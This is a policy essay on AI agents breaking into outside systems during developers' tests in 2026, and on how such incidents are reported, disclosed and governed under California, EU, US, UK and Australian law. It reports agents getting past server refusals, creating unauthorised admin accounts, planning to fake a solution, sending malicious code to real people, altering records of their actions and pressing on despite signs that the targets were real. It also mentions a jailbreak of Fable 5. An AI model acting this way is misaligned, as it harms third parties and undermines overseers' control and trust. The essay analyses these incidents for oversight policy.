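On the facts that OpenAI and the Australian government have disclosed, the Medicare breach doesn't meet California's definition. Nobody stole model weights, and nobody was hurt. The agent carried out something like a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is on the list of catastrophic behaviours, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The agent got round a government server's refusals, but there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. SB 53 was in force throughout, yet it seems OpenAI could tell California nothing for 29 days without breaking the law. The result would probably be the same in New York and Illinois.

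The EU's rules come closer to requiring a report. An agent that runs commands on a government server without permission has caused a cybersecurity breach, and the voluntary code sets a deadline for reporting serious ones. But OpenAI could argue that this breach wasn't serious, because the files were not particularly sensitive. It could also argue that a voluntary code can't widen the Act's own definition, which the breach doesn't obviously meet, or that the Act regulates models on the European market and this model was internal. A cautious company would report anyway, though it could make a reasonable case for not doing so.

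The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case for California's definition. The agents' message boards, unauthorised administrator accounts and plans to fake a legitimate solution could well amount to deception aimed at OpenAI's controls. The exception for tests doesn't clearly apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI. A regulator would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and lawyers could dispute what that phrase means. If the behaviour did demonstrate such a risk, OpenAI's report was due on 4 August, 15 days after its responders connected the two investigations.

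The other incidents of 2026 are easier to classify. The false murder tip, the 20 visa applications and the failed attacks on Canadian and American websites injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and none looks reportable in California. They fit the definition of a "control incident" in the October federal guidance much better, because it requires no injury, but reporting under that guidance is voluntary.

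Three of SB 53's four reporting triggers apply only after harm has occurred, which fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. In the bill's findings, California's legislators wrote that timely reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" and let the government respond when dangerous capabilities appear. The 24-hour rule covers *critical safety incidents* that pose an imminent risk of death, but apart from the deception case, an event becomes a critical safety incident only once it has caused harm. If an agent had broken into a hospital's systems and was about to switch off equipment, the developer might have no duty to report under SB 53 until a patient was hurt.

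The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 also required developers to report a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, when this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment repealed that provision.

### The case against a broad trigger

The main objection to a wider definition is that authorities would receive too many minor reports to read. Agents constantly misbehave in small ways, and a rule covering every uninstructed action would require developers to report all of them. OpenAI's email to Services Australia sat unread in a public inbox, which shows how a report can be overlooked.

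American agencies may have little capacity to spare. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about cyberattacks, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had been sending fewer alerts. He also said that the standards institute NIST now adds context to only some of the software flaws it lists. He attributed both changes to a lack of staff and money.

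This is a good argument against requiring a separate report for every odd thing an agent does, but a weaker one against requiring reports of unauthorised access to somebody else's system. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, based on a search meant to go back to November 2025. That works out at roughly two or three notices a week, which a small team could read. The number will grow as companies run more agents, but there will also be more reason to collect the reports.

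A reporting duty triggered by access would miss failed attempts like those on the Canadian archive, which are better reported in a periodic summary. California already has a reporting channel that could be used for this. Large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Their safety frameworks must also cover the risk that a model gets round oversight. The summaries currently cover only risks that could end in catastrophe.

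California could also adopt a better definition of a critical safety incident from the federal government. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if it is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law. This could make a voluntary federal document binding on the companies that choose it, although the October guidance probably doesn't qualify as it stands, since it leaves notification up to the company. California's own definition may last a while. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to do so for the definition of a critical safety incident.

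Companies also worry that a report will be used against them, which gives them a reason to interpret reporting requirements narrowly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

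The main American answer to that worry is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which predates the current generation of AI. Reporting is voluntary under the law, which is often called CISA 2015 and easily confused with the agency CISA. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the traces an attacker leaves, and "defensive measures" with the government or with each other.

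Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists the protections the law gives companies that share information about cyber threats. They are exempt from antitrust liability, which might otherwise arise when competitors exchange this information. They are also protected from liability for monitoring their own systems and for disclosing personal information related to a threat. They keep trade secret protection and legal privilege for what they share, the public can't obtain it through records requests, and federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

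In July, Hugging Face could have used the act to pass on the attackers' methods, and OpenAI to warn others about the flaw in its package store. It is less obvious that the agents' reasoning logs count as threat indicators. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update. The act also protects only the sharing, so a company that reports its agent's break-in could still be sued over the break-in itself. Perkins Coie describes sharing among private, federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies, so OpenAI's email to an Australian agency would seem not to be covered.

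The act had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November, and it lapsed again at the end of January 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that applied retroactively. A stopgap spending law then extended the act to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

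The act had not lapsed again by 3 December. That day, The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reported that Congress still had to pass a new funding law or extend the stopgap. According to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, another stopgap looked inevitable, and the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. The act would stay in force only if Congress included it again in the funding measure.

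In a letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), several industry associations wrote that a lapse would put at risk "Gold Eagle", a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch software flaws. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing, and Daniel hasn't seen much change either. He thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining, which would matter for AI incidents because many of the organisations that agents reach will never have shared threat information before.

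A long-term renewal has support in both parties. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants the law to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has put a ten-year extension, with a new statutory definition of AI, into its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Paul will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate on 3 January. Maggie Hassan, one of the committee's most senior remaining Democrats, has co-sponsored a bill to extend the act for ten years without changes, keeping its 2015 definitions.

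## What should be kept secret, and from whom?

At the end of July 2026, Google learned that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during a test of its hacking skills. Google made sure the three companies knew, but it told the public nothing until the Wall Street Journal reported the break-ins on 18 September. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to tell the public because the model had not damaged the companies.

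That argument is some reason to avoid a public announcement, but Google could hardly have used it to justify not telling the three companies. Disclosure to affected parties, authorities, legislators and the public should be four separate decisions, because each group needs different information and can do different things with it.

### How long Google, Anthropic and Meta took

Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of AI systems for several developers, ran the Gemini test. The model was supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment, which had internet access by mistake. Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as its target and entered two others with login details it found in public repositories. Google says the model stopped each time. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins,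 a Google security executive, as saying Google "ensured the three entities were made aware". According to a spokesperson in Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google also notified authorities.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, all three in Irregular's tests. It told Irregular on 27 July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers in late July. According to the same article, Meta said its own case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced cyberattack.

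Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the false murder tip while performing example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in or enter personal data but did not rule out submitting forms, as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports.

| Case (2026) | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to affected parties | Public disclosure | Discovery to public |
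|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Gemini enters three companies | May | End of July | — | 18 September, after a press report | About 7 weeks |
| Anthropic: three models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still unreached on 30 July | 30 July | 6 days |
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 9 to 39 days |
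| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic: 20 visa applications | May to August | Late September | By 9 October | 9 October | About 2 weeks |
| Meta: incident in an Irregular test | — | Late July | — | By 18 September | At most about 7 weeks |

A dash means the company statements and press accounts named above give no date. The dates for the tip come from the police, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The disclosure date for the January case comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

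In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incidents. The false tip became public after 83 days, and Anthropic did not notice it for the first 72, so the police would have waited more than ten weeks even if the company had published on the day it found out. With Gemini, between a third and a half of the delay came after Google knew, so Google's decision to stay silent mattered much more.

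### Affected parties

Affected parties have the strongest claim to be told quickly, because often only they can repair the damage. Anthropic reached two of its three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The runs against one company had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anyone else could also have found the login details that Gemini found in public repositories, and the owners had no particular reason to change them until they were told.

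Most reasons for secrecy don't justify keeping information from the affected party. There is good reason to hide an unrepaired weakness from strangers, but the owner has to know about it to repair it. An unfinished investigation is a reason to mark a notice as provisional rather than withhold it. The affected party may hold the records needed to finish the investigation, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon has conceded that his company should have shared even partial information. Possible commercial harm to the developer, such as a lawsuit by the affected party, gives only the developer a reason to withhold information.

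Deciding what to disclose is harder when a warning could expose an intelligence source. A signals-intelligence agency might learn of an agent's break-in because it is already watching the network the agent used, and a full warning could reveal that surveillance. Agencies can partly solve this with a "tearline", a less sensitive version of a report that officials can pass on without revealing the source. A hospital, for example, can check the right server without knowing how the agency learned of the break-in. In a few cases, naming the server would itself reveal the source, and officials then have to weigh the victim's losses against the loss of the source.

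Private notice also has limits as a defence. In one of the July cases, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in roughly an hour. A developer may not know who owns every such system, and can reach the owners it can't identify only with a public warning that names the package. In Philadelphia, the police would have had very little to repair if they had been notified, because a spam filter had already caught the tip. But if the tip had got through, investigators could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who did not exist.

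### Authorities

An authority can compare incidents that look isolated to everyone else. Irregular worked for several developers, so it could see that the same fault had affected them all. If each developer had used a different contractor with the same faulty set-up, only a body that received reports from all of them could have spotted the pattern. Such a body might also have prevented some of the later cases, but only if somebody had found the first one sooner. An Anthropic model broke into outside systems in January, months before the Gemini case. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so a reporting duty could not have produced a warning before then.

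Developers withhold information from authorities mainly because they fear enforcement, which also gives them a reason to read reporting rules narrowly. In the October interview that MeriTalk summarised, Jay Clayton, the head of the US Super Intelligence Force, asked companies for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue but also said of hacking by their products, "you are responsible". Governments could reduce this fear by having developers send the technical report to a cyber agency that cannot fine anyone, and by limiting what the regulator may do with it. The regulator should still learn that the incident happened, because otherwise developers could use the report to avoid enforcement.

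An unrepaired weakness is a slightly better reason to withhold information from an authority than from the affected party, because governments also suffer leaks and break-ins. But an authority can act on a first notice that doesn't describe the method of attack.

Authorities also lose much of the benefit of being told about an incident if everyone else hears at the same time. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October. It gave the Super Intelligence Force the details on 9 October, the day it published its report, according to a statement from the Force quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. This may be partly because the Force was only five days old.

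### Legislators

Legislators need to know how often incidents happen, how companies decide what to report and whether the law covers what went wrong. Very little of this information would help an attacker. After Anthropic answered Casar's first letter on 24 August, he asked for its internal rules on when staff must tell the company's leadership, affected parties and the government about an incident. He also asked what Anthropic still did not know about each incident. The company could answer both requests without naming a victim or describing a flaw.

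For the same reason, redactions that would be reasonable in a public report can be excessive in a document for a committee. Senator Hawley made roughly this complaint in OpenAI's case. Legislators may use what they learn to embarrass a company or a minister, but that is part of their job and can't justify secrecy in a democracy.

When a developer keeps an incident secret, legislators can miss how widespread a problem is. Members of Congress spent August and early September questioning OpenAI about Hugging Face, while Google already knew that Gemini had broken into three companies but had not said so. A legislator who thinks one developer is careless will want that developer investigated. If several developers have had similar failures with the same contractor, the case for rules about testing in general is stronger.

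Protecting intelligence sources is the one strong reason to withhold information about an incident, and even then the government should brief a small group in private. If nobody outside the executive knows about the incident, nobody can check whether the secrecy is really meant to protect a source.

### The public

The public has the weakest claim to technical details. Anthropic's October report left most of the affected bodies unnamed, at their request. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* attributes this to the risk of exposing vulnerabilities in their systems. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which a Claude model met an error in a university's public analysis tool and found a script on the server that would return any file. The model used the script to copy the script's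 own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. If Anthropic had named the university before the flaw was repaired, it would have directed attackers to the server.

But Anthropic could describe the incident without naming the university, so an unrepaired weakness justifies withholding the name and the method but doesn't justify hiding the event. Once the owner has repaired the weakness, even the name and method no longer need to be withheld for that reason. An agency that still wants anonymity after the repair may just want to avoid embarrassment.

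Anthropic's changing account of its own incidents supports the argument for withholding findings until an investigation is finished. In July, Anthropic told the public that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the models had mostly attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model usually carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed the model's biased reasoning and recklessness. It wrote that the wish to disclose quickly had constrained its first analysis and led it to use a search that missed the January case.

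The July account of what the three models did seems to have held up much better than the account of why they did it. Within days, a company can publish what happened and say it does not yet know why. If Anthropic had waited for the full analysis, the public would have learned what happened about six weeks later than it did.

Publicity can also warn the culprit, but this is usually a weaker reason for secrecy in a control incident than in a crime. In September 2025, Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that the company spent ten days banning accounts, notifying affected organisations and working with authorities, and that the public learned of the attacks about two months after they happened. Human attackers can read an announcement and destroy evidence,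 but an agent that its developer has already stopped can't. If copies of the agent are still running with internet access, however, they could read about a plan to contain them, so officials would have good reason to keep that plan secret.

Officials also worry about panic. *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that South Korea's president spoke of "considerable public concern and anxiety" after news that hackers had used an AI system in recent attacks. That describes anxiety rather than panic, and disaster researchers have generally found that mass panic is rare. The worry is most plausible for banks, because customers who doubt that a bank's systems are safe can sensibly withdraw their money and cause the failure they fear. That could justify delaying an announcement for hours while the bank checks its systems, but not weeks of silence about a statistics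 portal or a police tip line.

Commercial harm is a good reason to keep trade secrets confidential, but not to protect a company's reputation. Companies can more fairly complain that voluntary disclosure puts those that disclose at a disadvantage. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures led Bernie Sanders to demand that they pause development, while Google avoided that attention for weeks. Requiring every developer to disclose would fix this.

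Other developers clearly learned from OpenAI's announcement, since Anthropic started its search two days later and Google heard from Irregular within about ten days. Developers can also warn each other privately, as Irregular did, but a private warning reaches only the companies the sender contacts. Anthropic wrote in its October report that many of its cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and that common tests of web searching run on the live internet by default. Those facts are useful to any university or small company that runs the same tests.

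It is less clear whether voters can judge such incidents. They can understand the difference between a model that stopped and one that carried on, but they have to rely on the company's account to know which happened. Publishing the evidence helps, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 transcript. Most voters will never read it, but independent researchers can tell them whether the company's summary is fair.

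### Compromises that already exist

Security engineers, legislatures and aviation regulators have faced versions of this problem for decades, and several of their arrangements could work for AI incidents.

In **coordinated disclosure**, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the software's maker privately and sets a date for publication, so that the maker can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

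An agent that has broken in has already used the flaw, so the seven-day rule fits better. The method works less well for the agent's behaviour, because a developer can't fix a tendency to reckless action as it would a line of code, and might never publish if it waited for a complete fix. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5 in one of the tests.

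**Traffic-light markings.** The Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by an international association of incident-response teams, uses colours to show how widely a document may be shared. Red restricts it to the individuals who receive it. Amber allows them to share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, while a stricter amber excludes clients. Green allows sharing within a professional community but not in public, and "clear" sets no limit. A developer could mark a victim's name red and a description of its AI agent's behaviour green, so that other developers could search their own logs for similar behaviour. The markings have no legal force, so they depend on recipients complying because they want to keep receiving information.

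**Closed briefings.** US law requires the executive to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and members hear the details in secret. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders. Secrecy protects sources, but it can leave legislators unable to use what they hear. After a 2003 briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice-president that he could not evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the rules stopped him from consulting his staff. Members briefed on why an AI agent broke out of a test would face the same difficulty, so they would need cleared technical staff with them.

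**Confidential near-miss reports.** Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, look for patterns and publish the results. The aviation regulator agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

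A similar scheme would suit events like an OpenAI agent's failed attempt in May to reach the internet, and it would let engineers report problems that their managers preferred to ignore. Anonymity would be harder to protect, since there are thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers. The scheme should exclude actual break-ins, as aviation's excludes accidents, because they need a named report and an investigation.

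**Decisions about flaws the state has found.** US agencies sometimes discover software flaws they want to use for spying. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, an agency submits a new flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, and other agencies say whether they have an interest in it. A board with members from the security, economic and diplomatic departments then decides whether to keep the flaw secret. It weighs how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. The board can vote if its members disagree, and each year it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

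The process gives defenders a say, but the public sees almost none of the reasoning behind its decisions. It also doesn't cover poorly configured systems, which seem to have caused many of the 2026 incidents. If a developer's agent uses an unknown flaw, the developer should tell the software's maker at the same time as it tells any intelligence agency, so that the state has much less opportunity to keep the flaw for itself.

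### When the body that decides is at fault

All of these arrangements are weaker when the organisation that made the mistake also decides what to keep secret. Google judged its incident too harmless to announce, and the public learned of it from a newspaper. Anthropic plans to publish regularly about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when, but it will write those criteria itself. Its assessment that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact" may well be right, but outsiders have little to check it against while most of the affected organisations remain unnamed.

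Affected organisations can have the same conflict of interest. A government agency that asks a developer not to name it may be protecting an unrepaired server or hiding that its defences were poor. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, announced the false tip themselves, though their case was easier because their filter had worked.

Governments can also cause incidents. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Its researchers had deliberately switched on network access and turned off the cyber safeguards, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reports that the agent sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding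 tools to run malicious code. It later altered records of what it had done. Anthropic pointed to the test's "deliberately permissive conditions".

The institute deserves credit for publishing this, but it was judging its own test when it found that no real-world harm had resulted. If a similar incident occurred at a private company, the British government would probably ask the same institute how serious it was.

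An outside reviewer can reduce the problem. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets reviewers read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with them. It runs for eight weeks, while reviewers spent six days at OpenAI. But Anthropic chose to invite METR and must consent to any extension.

A firmer rule would let the body at fault ask for secrecy but have someone else decide. A cyber agency could decide for a developer, and an independent auditor who reports to the legislature could decide for an agency. Each request would have to include the audience, the reason and an expiry date, such as the day the owner repairs the flaw. Whoever decides would still depend on logs that the body at fault controls, so the law would also have to require that body to preserve them as soon as it suspects an incident.

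## What can a government order a developer to do?

On 12 June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers worldwide. They stayed off for about 18 days. The letter was an export control, which in AI the government had until then applied almost entirely to computer chips. Other governments have well-established powers to demand records, but most would also have to stretch existing laws to stop a model, using ones about telephones, defence supplies or natural disasters. The EU is the main exception, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use an explicit power to take a model off the European market.

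### Keeping and handing over records

The mildest order is to preserve evidence. Under the US Stored Communications Act, an agency can require a provider of communication or remote computing services to keep records for 90 days, and can renew this once. The agency doesn't have to prove anything or ask a judge, because it still needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to read the records. The act covers customers' conversations with a chatbot much more clearly than a company's logs of its own tests, and whether it applies to those logs is untested. Destroying records is also a crime, but only if the person intended to obstruct a federal investigation. A company that routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days to save space would probably break neither law.

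To obtain the records, a US agency would normally use a subpoena or a similar demand, like those the Federal Trade Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The company can ask a court to narrow or cancel it. The president could also try using the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for securing military supplies, which allows him to demand information and inspect premises where this helps him administer the act. President Biden relied on it in 2023 for an order that required developers of powerful models to tell the government about planned training runs, security measures and safety test results (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act authorized it.

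The EU's power applies more directly. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a provider's technical documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline. A provider that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

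### Inspecting the model

A developer's documents may not show what its model does. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory unit, evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence,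 but it could count against some of the most experienced groups, such as METR, which has a review agreement with Anthropic.

In the United States, investigators can enter a developer's offices or seize its computers with a search warrant. A judge must first find probable cause that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The company usually learns of the warrant when officers arrive, and has to challenge it afterwards. In a control incident, a warrant would be easiest to get before anyone knew what had happened. Hugging Face reported what looked like an attack by a human, which is clearly a crime. Once investigators learn that nobody instructed the agent, they will find it harder to name the crime they are investigating.

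### Taking a model off the European market

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. It can also request safety measures if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The AI Office may hold talks with the provider first, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers in them. A provider that ignores a request can face the same maximum fine as one that fails to report an incident.

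The Commission's quickest tool is an order for urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, which it can issue before it opens formal proceedings. This power is in the implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must find both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and a prima facie infringement, meaning that the provider appears, on first examination, to have broken the act.

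The second condition could be hard to meet, because a provider might follow every rule and still lose control of a model. The Commission would then have to find a breach quickly, and would probably look at the provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. A provider could also argue that an implementing regulation can't create a power to give orders, because the AI Act only mentions *requests*. No court is known to have ruled on this.

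Providers get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, but the regulation sets no such period for interim measures. A recital of the act, reproduced by Springlex, gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules where needed. Those rules normally allow ten working days to respond, but in urgent cases authorities can act first and hear the company afterwards. The provider can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Suing does not suspend the order, so the provider must separately ask the court for a suspension.

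All of these powers concern models on the European market. They are a good way to stop a company from selling a model there, but the Commission may have no power over a model that nobody has put on sale. In several of the 2026 incidents, the models were running in their developers' own tests.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In a letter that arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time on a Friday, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban included foreign nationals on the company's own staff, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, formally imposed a licence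 requirement for any export, re-export or transfer of the models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

The government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop people from using the model to hack. The model itself had not acted out of control. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

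The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says they were fairly common for chip sales to China, but that none had been this broad. The letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, had a narrow legal basis. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it cited a provision on emerging technology and a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, but applied to foreigners of every nationality.

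The bigger legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad sends a question and gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review points out that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls, and had said that potential access to a technology does not release it. The government's best reply is that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered it.

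No court settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The company argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. The case might have been hard to win anyway, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that an order breaches the Constitution or clearly exceeds the statute.

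The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic also promised new filters and government access to models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved. The order had doubtful legal support, but it gave the administration influence over future releases at both companies.

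A ban on foreigners' access would work badly in a control incident. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Such a ban would not have stopped that test, because American staff could have run it on American computers.

### Shutting down computers and taking over

Beyond restricting a model, a government might want to switch off the computers it runs on or take over the company's operations. The laws below are the main ones that might allow this in the United States, Britain and Australia. No government is known to have used any of them to stop an AI system.

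| Law | Who decides | What the government must show | Limits and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US) | President | Orders are necessary or appropriate for national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure | Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it; courts can review orders but tend to defer on defence |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (US) | President | An unusual and extraordinary threat from largely outside the country | Courts can check that an order fits the act, which bars controls on "informational materials" |
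| Communications Act, section 706 (US) | President | War or the threat of war, for wired networks; a wider range of emergencies, for radio | The government must pay compensation; courts can review whether the act applies |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (UK) | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if waiting would be dangerous | An emergency threatening serious damage, an urgent need to act, and existing laws that may be too slow or weak | Regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case; courts can strike them down |
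| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (Australia) | Home affairs minister; the prime minister and defence minister must also agree before the state steps in | A serious incident affecting critical infrastructure, a material risk to the country and no other adequate law | Authorisations last up to 20 days; the ordinary statute on judicial review does not apply, but constitutional review does |

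Section 706, a war power, looks like the most direct American route, since it lets the president close facilities for "wire communication". A data centre might count as one, but Congress was thinking of telegraphs and telephones, and an accident at an AI company is not a war. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies supply things than to stopping them. It lets the president allocate "facilities", so a government lawyer could argue that the president may take computing power from an agent by giving it to somebody else, but this would be a stretch. According to Harvard Law Review, the emergency economic powers are an even shakier basis for the Fable order than export law. They would fit still less well if an American company's agent broke loose at home.

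A search warrant may be more useful than any of these if an agent has spread to other people's machines. In 2021 a federal court allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of private servers running Microsoft's email software without asking the owners first. That code came from criminal hackers, though, so the government could cite a crime.

Wasil and colleagues imagine a government that halts a dangerous project and secures its weights within 48 hours, then probably nationalises AI development. Existing law might allow a government to halt a project, but it almost certainly would not allow it to nationalise the industry. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he could not do this without authority from Congress. Even a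 ruling that quick would leave time for an AI agent to do a great deal.

British ministers could, on paper, go further. Emergency regulations can allow them to requisition or destroy property, with or without compensation, so ministers could presumably shut a data centre or put officials in charge of one. The measures must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law. No government has made such regulations, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so ministers would have little experience to draw on.

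Australia's law is more specific about computers. Officials can order the operator of a critical asset to do something or stop doing it. If the operator is unwilling or unable to respond to a cyber incident, the Australian Signals Directorate can access, change or disconnect its systems. These powers would help a hospital whose systems an AI agent had entered. They would be much less useful against the agent's developer, which usually does not operate critical infrastructure in Australia.

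### Proposals for a shutdown power

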